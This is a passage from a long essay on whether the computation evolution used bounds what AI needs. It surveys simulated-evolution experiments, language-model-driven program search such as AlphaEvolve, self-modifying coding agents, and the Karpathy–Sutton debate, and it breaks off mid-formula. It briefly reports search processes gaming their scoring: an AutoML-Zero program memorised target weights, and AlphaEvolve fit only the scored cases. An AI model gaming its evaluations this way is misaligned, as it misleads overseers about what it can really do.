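Neither total includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere pointed out that we can't calculate what a neuron does without knowing what stimuli reach it. A simulation of evolution would therefore need to include the surroundings as well as the brains, just as a program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its own network. Sempere didn't know how large the error was. His examples of simulated worlds ranged from the video game Minecraft, which runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, to a planet with a complex atmosphere, which might need far more computing power than current supercomputers have.

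Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculated the total computation for these examples. Running Minecraft's hardware for a billion years would take 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and running the hardware for one simulation of the Earth's atmosphere would take at least 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. Both totals are negligible compared with 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

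But one game of Minecraft can't hold 10<sup>21</sup> worms. If every worm needed its own copy, simulating the games would take 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP, fifty million times as much as simulating the brains. The computation needed for the environment therefore depends mainly on how many animals can share it and how much detail each animal needs.

Ahuja and Schmidt describe a blogger's estimate that simulating every molecule, the most extreme approach, would take 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP. They add that this is probably too low, because it allows only one operation per second for each atom. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that copying nature so closely would be the best way to evolve intelligence. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly, and it could test a creature's competence with far less computation than its brain would use in a lifetime. Many AI programs already work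 in simple worlds such as games and symbolic mathematics, but nobody knows whether general intelligence could evolve in one.

### A limit from sunlight

The Earth's energy supply also limits how much computation evolution could have used. Ege Erdil, whose calculation Ahuja and Schmidt summarize, started with the sunlight the planet receives and the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. He then greatly reduced the total because living things use far more energy than that minimum and most sunlight doesn't power any computation. His estimate was 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP over a billion years.

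Ahuja and Schmidt based their estimate on the energy efficiency of people instead of the physical minimum. They assumed that a joule of energy in a human body supports more computation than an average joule of sunlight. Treating all the sunlight as if people had used it should therefore give an upper bound. They report a bound of 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP based on the energy in a person's food, and 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP based on the energy the brain uses. Both are slightly below Cotra's figure.

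The inputs Ahuja and Schmidt describe seem to give a much larger number. The Earth receives about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules a year, or 4 × 10<sup>33</sup> in a billion years. A brain that does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on 20 watts does 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight would power 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP, about three million times their bound. Even the lowest estimate they cite for the brain, 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, gives 2 × 10<sup>44</sup>. Either their bounds contain a mistake, or their description of the method leaves out a further reduction, perhaps for sunlight that never reaches an animal. They posted the work as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked, so it is not a good reason to lower Cotra's figure.

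One limit of this approach is that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself uses, so the Earth's energy might not be enough to power a simulation of its own history.

### What an engineer could leave out

The environment raises the estimate, but an engineer could avoid much of what evolution spent. Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste:

- Natural selection rewards intelligence only when it helps an animal breed, and a better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature.
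- In very dangerous surroundings, animals die before learning can pay off.
- Much of the selection acts on other traits, as in the endless race between immune systems and parasites.
- The same lethal mutations keep occurring, because nothing records that they failed before.
- Populations get stuck on mediocre designs, which an engineer could help to prevent by setting a series of gradually harder tests.

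Cotra adds that the size of an animal population depends on how much food and space there is. Nothing adjusts that size to minimize the computation needed to evolve intelligence, so the populations were probably much larger than necessary.

Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know". That range is too wide to be much help. Cutting Cotra's total by 5 orders of magnitude would leave 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, which is still far out of reach. Cutting it by 25 would leave 10<sup>16</sup>, which the best supercomputer of 2012 could do in a second. No one evolved a mind on that machine, so the largest savings and the lowest estimates of the computation needed can't both be right.

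If our ancestors evolved intelligence partly by luck, an engineer would need many runs to repeat it, which would push the required computation back up. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's estimate that this adds at most six orders of magnitude, though the estimate relies on Hanson's model of alien civilizations.

### What people have spent so far

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cites the same estimate and asks forecasters whether anyone will reach 10<sup>27</sup> before June 2027. Companies often keep these numbers secret, so later models may already have used more. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the record from Epoch's data and warns that estimates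 for recent models can change.

Grok 4's total is about 14 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Cotra's worms, at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, would match Grok 4's total in 50 seconds. Cotra used a comparison like this to argue that engineers are far more efficient than evolution. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in training, which is less than a second of evolutionary history. If engineers needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals.

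The argument is persuasive for particular skills such as recognizing objects, but less so for language models, which learn from human writing and so don't start from the same point as the worms.

According to Epoch, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, training runs would reach 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP about twenty years after Grok 4. But part of the growth comes from spending more money each year, and nobody can increase spending indefinitely.

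### One human upbringing

Evolution took 600 million years to produce the human brain, but each brain learns what it knows in a few decades. Cotra's lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while growing up. A brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This is 17 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor and about 1/500 of the computation used to train Grok 4.

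This comparison depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. Ahuja and Schmidt note that published estimates range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. At the highest estimate, a single upbringing would take 7 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, far more than any known training run.

Even using her central figure, Cotra doubted that a machine could learn with as little computation as a child. Evolution may have given babies an intuitive grasp of faces, objects and the structure of language from birth. The networks of 2020 also needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, learned from 300 billion pieces of text, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Cotra therefore guessed that training would need about a thousand times the lifetime anchor. She later raised that guess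 because companies could already afford the lower amounts of computation and had produced nothing transformative.

Her other hypotheses fall between the two anchors. Three of them start with a network about as powerful as a brain and differ in its "horizon", roughly how much experience the system needs before it can tell whether it did well. For a short horizon this is seconds or minutes, for a medium one hours or days, and for a long one months or years. The genome hypothesis also uses a long horizon but assumes that the system has only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 750 million. These are her middle estimates for 2020 and the probability she gave each hypothesis:

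| Hypothesis | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

Cotra thought it 80% likely that engineers would need less computation than the evolution hypothesis predicts, even without new methods. This probability is her judgment, and she says other people could reasonably choose a different one.

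### How quickly methods improve

All these figures assume the methods of 2020. Better methods reach the same result with less computation, and researchers disagree about how fast methods improve. Cotra relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. She forecast slower progress for transformative AI, about 1.3 times a year, because researchers can't directly optimize for a system that nobody has built.

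In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the writer Scott Alexander compared Ajeya Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, 1.3 times a year, with Epoch's later estimate of 3 times a year. Over twenty years, the first rate reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 200, and the second by a factor of more than three billion. Alexander says the apparent rate can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and hard ones.

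The rate of improvement also depends on the level of performance we choose. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Paul Christiano described tests with chess programs. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computation that the winner used. But the 1995 software could not reach the 2015 standard on any realistic amount of hardware, so the improvement was far greater when measured against that standard.

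These rates come mostly from programs that people train or write, and evolutionary search might improve more slowly. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* points out that Cotra's spreadsheet allows a separate rate for each anchor. He adds that the evolution anchor's rate hardly matters, because he expects nobody will ever need anything close to the amount of computation that anchor assumes.

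### Does counting computation make sense?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about human-level AI since the 1990s, rejects the whole approach. In his essay, he imagines arguing with several forecasters, one of whom estimates that evolution used 10<sup>43</sup> operations. Yudkowsky replies that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that we will get human-level AI once we can supply a computer with 20 watts. That inference looks absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that we take comparisons of computation seriously only because we know so little about how either turns it into thought.

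He also says that anyone could have predicted that the evolutionary figure was too high. People who propose to evolve a mind do so because they don't know how to design one. As they learn more, they will find methods that need less computation, even if nobody can say in advance which ones.

The objection is strong against treating 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP as a forecast of how much computation AI will need, but weaker against treating it as an upper bound. Someone with twenty watts of power still has no method for making a mind, whereas someone with enough computation to rerun evolution could make one by rerunning it, provided that somebody can supply a suitable world and that our ancestors weren't extraordinarily lucky. Yudkowsky's claim that the figure was too high is compatible with its being an upper bound.

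Another comment on Yudkowsky's essay adds that the computation evolution used is a bound on the whole human search for AI, including researchers' thinking and failed experiments, not just on the final training run. Comparing Grok 4 with evolution makes engineers look more efficient than they are, because it compares one successful run with a total that includes every failure.

By 2026, Alexander thought Cotra's main forecast, which put transformative AI around the 2050s, was too late. He still defended her method because progress had come largely from more computation, as she expected, and the new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted had not appeared. He blamed the error mostly on her low estimate of algorithmic progress. When another analyst put Epoch's growth rates into a later version of the model, its forecast moved to 2030. Alexander thought the choice of anchors mattered little, because the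 highest and lowest roughly cancel out and a brain-sized network with a medium horizon gives nearly the same answer by itself. He gives the evolution anchor as 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 10<sup>41</sup>.

Critics of this defence say that a forecast should be judged by whether it was right, and that Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier date was closer. They also distrust averaging several estimates, which reduces error if each is a noisy measurement of the same thing but doesn't help if the estimates have no real connection to the answer. Their main example is the evolution anchor, since it is hard to see why the computation done inside individual worms should bear on what it takes to make a human mind. They also think Alexander underrates a change in how AI improves. Recent systems have gained a lot by computing for longer when they answer a question, and Cotra's model doesn't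 include this.

I think the critics are right about the worms and Alexander is right about the growth rates. But the dispute is mostly about dates and hardly tests the evolution anchor, which had only a tenth of the weight in Cotra's forecast.

### What an upper bound can tell us

An upper bound is most useful against the view that no amount of computation would be enough. Anyone who accepts the conditions for rerunning evolution has to accept that a finite amount would be enough, even if nobody ever discovers how intelligence works. Cotra's figure may be too low to serve as an upper bound, because it omits the computation needed to simulate the environment, which could take very little or far more than the brains, and because it assumes that one evolutionary history's worth of computation would be enough.

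A bound obtained by adding up the activity of worms also can't show how much less computation engineers will need. They could need just under 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP or close to the 10<sup>24</sup> of a human upbringing, depending on how much of what evolution built into a baby they have to rediscover and how efficiently they can do it. One way to learn more is to simulate evolution on a small scale and measure how much ability it produces for the computation it uses.

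## Experiments that evolve intelligent behaviour in computers

Researchers have run evolution inside computers for decades, on a scale far too small to repeat natural history. These experiments let them start again from the same ancestor, change one condition and see whether the result is different, which no biologist can do with octopuses.

### Avida and the need for stepping stones

In Avida, short programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for computing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it to study how a feature that needs many parts at once can arise in small steps. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Roughly one copy in five contained an error that changed, added or removed an instruction. Each run lasted about 16,000 generations, where a generation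 is the time the original program took to copy itself.

A program could speed itself up by performing logic functions on strings of 32 zeros and ones. Each of the two simplest functions doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 at each position where they match. The language's only logic instruction was NAND ("not and"). EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions to move the strings around. The shortest version that Lenski and colleagues could write by hand had 19 instructions.

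When they rewarded EQU and eight simpler functions, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU, but none of 50 did when they rewarded only EQU. The EQU-only populations went through more different programs, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million, so a lack of attempts does not explain their failure. There are about 5.6 × 10<sup>70</sup> possible programs of the ancestor's length, so neither group could have found EQU by going through them all. In principle, 16 mutations to the ancestor were enough to produce EQU, but selection would not have favoured the intermediate stages unless some of them were useful.

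No particular intermediate stage was necessary, though. Lenski and colleagues ran ten more populations under each of 36 conditions, leaving one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded each time. EQU evolved at least once under every condition, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34%). The rate was 46% when every function earned a reward, but the difference could be due to chance.

Some of the changes that led to EQU were also harmful. In one population that the researchers traced step by step, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change, and 18 of the changes up to then were harmful. The change just before EQU destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever carried it. The next mutation produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful one, EQU disappeared. A search that accepted only improvements would have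 discarded the parent of the program that performed EQU, much as rewarding robots for approaching a maze's exit trapped them in a dead end.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding the right intermediate functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, so the experiment tested exactly what Darwin proposed. This is a good answer in biology, but an engineer trying to evolve intelligence would still have to find the intermediates. Lenski and colleagues could rank logic functions by difficulty because they could count the NAND operations each one needs, and nobody has a similar ranking for the abilities that lead to human intelligence.

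### Evolving a learning rule

EQU is a fixed skill. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried instead to evolve programs that learn. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made a prediction and learned from the correct answer. All three started empty. A mutation could insert or delete an instruction, change a detail of one, or replace a whole part at random. The researchers provided 65 operations that people typically meet by the end of high school, leaving out derivatives and everything specific to machine learning. The search repeatedly drew a few programs at random, added a mutated copy of the best one to the population and removed the oldest program in the population.

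One study compared evolving programs with writing them entirely at random. On the easy problem of fitting a linear relationship, random search produced an acceptable program about once in ten million attempts, and evolution was five times as efficient. Evolution's advantage grew as the problems got harder, and on nonlinear data random search found no acceptable programs.

A small neural network with random weights had generated the correct answers for the nonlinear data. When there was only one such task, the search produced a program that contained that network's weights and so scored well without learning anything. This no longer worked with as many as a hundred tasks, each needing different weights, and the search then produced backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating a network's gradient. But for this experiment Real and colleagues had allowed only the operations that such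 a network uses and had fixed the length of each part of the program to match a known solution.

A second experiment, without those restrictions, evolved programs to distinguish two kinds of object in tiny photographs. The best evolved program was right 84.06% of the time, compared with 82.22% for a simple two-layer network designed by people and 77.65% for a linear method, both tuned with the same total computation. The evolved program used several techniques researchers already knew, such as rescaling the gradient to a fixed length.

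The programs also adapted to the amount of training data. When Real and colleagues provided only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved programs that added random noise, which helps a learner avoid memorizing its data. None of the 30 runs with 800 examples evolved this technique.

As AI research, this result is now dated. The networks that the evolved programs beat were simple even in 2020, and the programming language used in the search couldn't express the convolutions that image networks of the time relied on. The search also took a lot of computation. The photograph experiment ran 10,000 processes for about five days, and at the reported speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second per process, it tested roughly 10 to 40 trillion programs.

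### Evolving bodies and eyes

Animals inherit bodies as well as learning rules, and a body can make learning easier. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021), Gupta and colleagues evolved the bodies of simulated creatures that had to learn to control their bodies. Over a few generations, selection favoured bodies that made the necessary behaviour easier to learn. This is the Baldwin effect, in which something that individuals first had to learn gradually becomes inherited. Creatures with the evolved bodies also learned many new tasks better and faster, probably because their bodies were more stable and used less energy.

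In *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) similarly evolved eyes in simulated animals. The first animals each had a single eye with one light receptor. An evolutionary algorithm changed the eyes from one generation to the next, and every animal learned its behaviour from scratch by reinforcement learning. Its score on a visual task then determined how much it influenced the next generation.

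Tiwary and colleagues evolved separate populations of simulated animals in different worlds. The population that had to run through a maze without hitting the walls evolved seven eyes with four receptors each, spread around the head. The population that had to tell food from poison by a fine surface pattern evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each. Both started from the same animal, so the task seems to have caused the difference. In other runs, lenses evolved as a way to gather more light without blurring the image. A bigger neural network could not make up for a poor eye in the simulations.

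*What if eye...?* doesn't reproduce the history of vision, and its simulated genes directly specify traits such as the number of eyes, without growth from an embryo. Each simulated world contained one task, which the researchers chose. An engineer who wants general intelligence would need a world with a great many tasks, including some that nobody has thought of.

### The case for open-ended evolution

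Kenneth Stanley, who worked on the maze experiment, and the computer scientist Jeff Clune think evolution could supply those tasks itself. Stanley points out that evolution on Earth produced photosynthesis, flight and the human mind in one continuous run, with no final goal. He and his colleagues described building a program with this property, called open-endedness, as a grand challenge for AI.

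In a 2019 paper on "AI-generating algorithms", or AI-GAs, Clune contrasted this approach with the usual one, in which people discover the components of intelligence one at a time and then try to combine them. He argued that, with enough computing power, learned parts of AI systems tend to replace hand-designed ones. He proposed automating the search for network designs, learning rules, and the environments in which a learner trains. He thought either approach might produce general AI first, but that researchers had put too little effort into AI-GAs.

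AutoML-Zero is an early attempt at the second of these searches. The third has been the hardest, because artificial worlds tend to stop producing anything new. In Avida, for example, once the population that Lenski and colleagues traced could perform all nine rewarded functions, there were no others it could gain energy from. Tierra, an earlier digital world, evolved parasites that used other programs' copying instructions, but it too eventually stopped producing major innovations. Nobody knows whether a larger world would prevent this or whether artificial worlds lack some other property of nature.

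Novelty alone is easy to produce, since a stream of random digits is always new. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition of open-endedness that therefore requires a system's products to be both novel and learnable to an observer. But a program also needs a way to tell promising novelties from pointless ones. Recent projects use language models for this, which have learned a lot about what people find interesting. This brings human judgment back into a process that was supposed to need little of it.

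### Letting a language model propose the changes

Language models can also supply the mutations. A random change to a working program usually breaks it, but a model trained on human code can suggest changes a programmer might have tried. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions an early system, Evolution through Large Models, and *The Little Scientist* (2026) credits another, FunSearch, with first applying the method to mathematical discovery.

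The best known of these systems is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), one loop goes as follows:

1. A person provides instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that can score any candidate.
2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database and combines them with a prompt.
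3. A language model reads these and writes a modification.
4. AlphaEvolve compiles the new program and runs the evaluator on it.
5. It ranks the results, adds only the best correct programs to the database and returns to the second step.

The database could easily fill with near copies of one good program. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve can keep separate populations, or save the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

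The most famous result from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* reports a method that needs only 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

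Saving one multiplication matters because the method can treat a large matrix as a 4×4 table of smaller ones and multiply those in the same way. The number of multiplications for *n*×*n* matrices then grows as *n*<sup>2.792</sup> instead of *n*<sup>2.807</sup>. For matrices with 4,096 rows, six rounds of repetition cut the multiplications by about 12%. This doesn't translate directly into speed, because the method also adds and subtracts. By September 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gave a version for ordinary numbers with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, but it reported no measured gain in running time.

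Google DeepMind (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve started from a bare skeleton and, over 15 mutations, evolved a program that uses gradient descent to search for methods like the 48-step one. Variation and selection therefore improved the search procedure, while gradient descent found the 48-step method.

In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* used the system in the same way to improve the best known bound on how fast the work of multiplying very large matrices must grow with their size. Unlike a young animal, each new program started with the best solution its parent had found, which improved the results.

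People still did much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A program can also score well without capturing a general principle. In one problem from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve found the best construction for every perfect square when it was scored only on those cases. Some of its programs gave the right answers without identifying the principle behind them.

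### Programs that modify themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to a program that writes software. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that would rewrite itself only when it could prove the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues test each change instead.

The system starts with one coding agent, a language model connected to tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the resulting agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it still works and can still edit code. Agents with poor scores stay in the archive in case they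 later lead to better ones.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults to repair, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. Polyglot is a useful check because language models have probably seen SWE-bench in training and are less likely to have seen Polyglot. Evolution left the language model unchanged and improved only the code around it, with changes such as better editing tools and ways of reviewing proposed solutions.

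That code already has many successors. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) surveys 31 works from 2025 and 2026 on improving agents and the software around them. One of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. This makes sense if a mediocre program can be the ancestor of the best one, as in Avida.

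In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also made the procedure that proposes improvements editable. That procedure was fixed in the original machine, which relied on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting itself. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, wouldn't help an agent do that. The new version matched the original on Polyglot and also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. The changes it made to itself included adding a lasting memory and a record of past performance. When the researchers moved an evolved agent to a new domain, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes improvements rather than the part that does the task.

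*Hyperagents* is the strongest evidence so far that such a system can improve how it improves. But in the main experiments, people still set the tasks, tests and rule for choosing parents, and the language model stayed the same. The paper says that it does not show unlimited or self-accelerating progress.

Other successors have moved away from evolution. *The Little Scientist* replaces mutation and crossover with an agent that predicts why a change should help and then studies how it failed. In *AgentDiscover* (October 2026), the agent chooses what to try next without a fixed evolutionary loop, and an outside program only scores the results.

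### How much of the work does selection do?

A language model can rewrite half a program at once, use a technique from an unrelated field and respond to a description of what went wrong. By Boudry and Friederich's standard, this makes these systems much less Darwinian than Avida. They still keep a population and select which members to copy, but this selection might contribute little if the model's suggestions are good enough.

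In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an openly available system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The first method asks a language model for many separate programs and takes the best. The second shows the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores, and asks for more. With a budget of $20 per problem, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second did so on six.

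How people stated the problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, where lower scores are better, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so the search covered a wider class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Expert hints in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best known packing of circles in a square in all three runs with the hints and in only one without them.

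The comparison is limited because Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so chance may have decided some of the results. They also couldn't run AlphaEvolve, which is not public. On the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve had reached 593, while neither simple method got past 438 and ShinkaEvolve stopped at 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a bigger budget and more expert knowledge, so selection may not explain the gap, but long searches may need selection more than short ones do.

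Selection can also favour a poor design that scored well by luck. Gideoni and colleagues used these methods to design ways of combining a language model's several answers to the same competition mathematics problem. The scores varied so much by chance that every automated search chose a poor design. Taking the most common answer did better on new problems.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four such agents, with 100 rounds in each run. The winning program was typically only six edits from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming problems. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines previously deleted from an ancestor program. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but adding an outside software library or changing the program's structure was more likely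 to raise the score.

Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much of the progress came only from adjusting numbers. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned the numbers with a standard statistical method, using 24 tests per program and leaving the programs' structure unchanged. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared with the end of the run, the tuned program equalled or beat the final result, so the later rounds of evolution had added little that ordinary tuning could not.

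Selection may matter more when a program has to build on its own changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine did worse when each agent could build only on the latest version, and *Hyperagents* reports little or no progress when either self-modification or open-ended search was removed. The Darwin Gödel Machine result shows that keeping old versions helps, but not that favouring high-scoring ones does. Testing that would require keeping the old versions and choosing at random which ones to modify.

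None of these experiments removes the language model and relies on selection alone. AutoML-Zero comes closest, but it uses trillions of random programs, while the newer systems use hundreds of informed suggestions. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the newer systems probably need fewer attempts mostly because of what the language model learned from code people had already written.

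## What trained AI systems inherit from evolution

Like AlphaEvolve, most leading AI systems now start from a model trained on human writing. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, thinks developers rely on this writing because they don't know how to rerun evolution. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution", he wrote in an October 2025 post, *Animals vs Ghosts*.

He means that both give a learner somewhere to start. At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse and was trained by reinforcement learning. He told Dwarkesh Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that this was far too early, because an agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward and so has nothing to learn from. Suppose a task takes ten correct actions in a row and a random agent has a 1% chance of getting each one right. It will succeed about once in 10<sup>20</sup>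 attempts. An agent that gets each action right 80% of the time will succeed in about one attempt in nine, which is often enough for rewards to improve it. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, which has already learned roughly what a web page is for.

Evolution gives animals some abilities at birth. Karpathy's example is a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth and can't have learned to do so by trial and error. He concludes that evolution somehow encodes the necessary wiring in DNA. Language models get their initial abilities by imitating documents, so he calls them ghosts rather than animals. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy (2025) describes animal intelligence as a small region in a large space of possible intelligences, and says the need to stay alive in a dangerous physical world shaped it. Pretraining applies no such pressure, so it may give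 models the kind of starting abilities that evolution gives animals without giving them an animal's drives.

Patel objected that evolution and pretraining supply different things. DNA can't hold the strength of every connection in a brain, so evolution must provide a way of acquiring knowledge more than the knowledge itself. But a language model's parameters contain a great deal of knowledge. Karpathy answered that during pretraining the network picks up facts and also develops general procedures, such as the ability to work out an unfamiliar pattern from a few examples in a prompt. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the parameters.

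Karpathy suspects that memorized facts hold models back by making them rely on memory when they face something new. He would like to remove most of these facts and keep a "cognitive core" that can still solve problems. If the problem-solving procedures can work without the facts, such a core would be much closer to what an animal inherits.

### Sutton's case against imitation

Karpathy wrote his post after hearing Patel interview Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. Sutton thinks imitating people is the wrong foundation for AI. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he argued that no animal learns from examples of correct output, because an animal's output is muscle movement and nobody can show it how to move its muscles. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris,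 but the child has to discover how to pronounce "Paris". Sutton's colleague Khurram Javed added that copying someone else's mouth movements exactly would probably produce a different sound, because people's mouths differ.

The interviewers replied that squirrels jump well but can't prove theorems, which people learn to do at school. Sutton agreed that language and teaching are extremely important but regards them as additions to an ability animals already have. Javed pointed out that people a thousand years ago had much the same brains and could presumably have learned modern skills if they had grown up among us. He wants a machine to absorb human culture too, as one part of its experience.

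Sutton is open to giving a machine human knowledge. He says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and he expects future robots to start from copies of earlier ones. But he objects that a language model stops learning once its developers release it. Information in a prompt can change its answers, but its parameters stay fixed. Javed allows for exceptions such as the code editor Cursor, whose makers update its models using data from many users at once.

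Sutton and Javed think learning can never finish, because the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it. They call this the big world hypothesis, and use it to argue that data that people design will always fall short. To build a drone that navigates by echoes like a bat, for instance, engineers would first have to learn enough about echolocation to create the right training data. They wouldn't need to do this if the drone learned from its own flights.

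Patel defended imitation on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He described it as reinforcement learning with very short episodes, in which the model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) and its reward depends on whether the prediction was right. He also compared human data to fossil fuels, which run out but can sustain a civilization until it reaches its next source of energy. Unlike the reinforcement learning Sutton cares about, however, pretraining doesn't show the model what its own actions would have caused, because the next word of the document is the same whatever the model predicts.

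In June 2026 Sutton put the objection more strongly, saying that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own output and therefore can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are a partial counterexample. But people wrote the program that scored its suggestions, so Sutton could reply that the discovery depended on evaluation the language model can't do itself.

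### What Oak Lab has shown

Sutton and Javed announced their own company, Oak Lab, in July 2026. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the lab will focus on learning from experience in real time, without large datasets. Sutton had outlined the design in his NeurIPS 2025 talk, *The Oak Architecture*. Every part of the system would keep learning, every parameter would have its own learning speed, and the system would keep inventing abstractions to plan with.

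The company's first research post concerns the learning speeds. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* explains that ordinary gradient descent spreads the blame for an error across all of a network's parameters, so the network partly learns noise. Oak Lab's method, NetworkIDBD, extends an algorithm called IDBD that Sutton published in 1992. In the original, a prediction is a weighted sum of inputs. After an error δ, the weight on input *x*<sub>*i*</sub> changes by

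α<sub>*i*</sub>δ*x*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where α<sub>*i*</sub> is that weight's own step size. The algorithm also keeps a fading record, *h*<sub>*i*</sub>, of recent changes to the weight, and adjusts the logarithm of the step size by

θδ*x*<sub>*i*</sub>*h*<sub>*i*</sub>,

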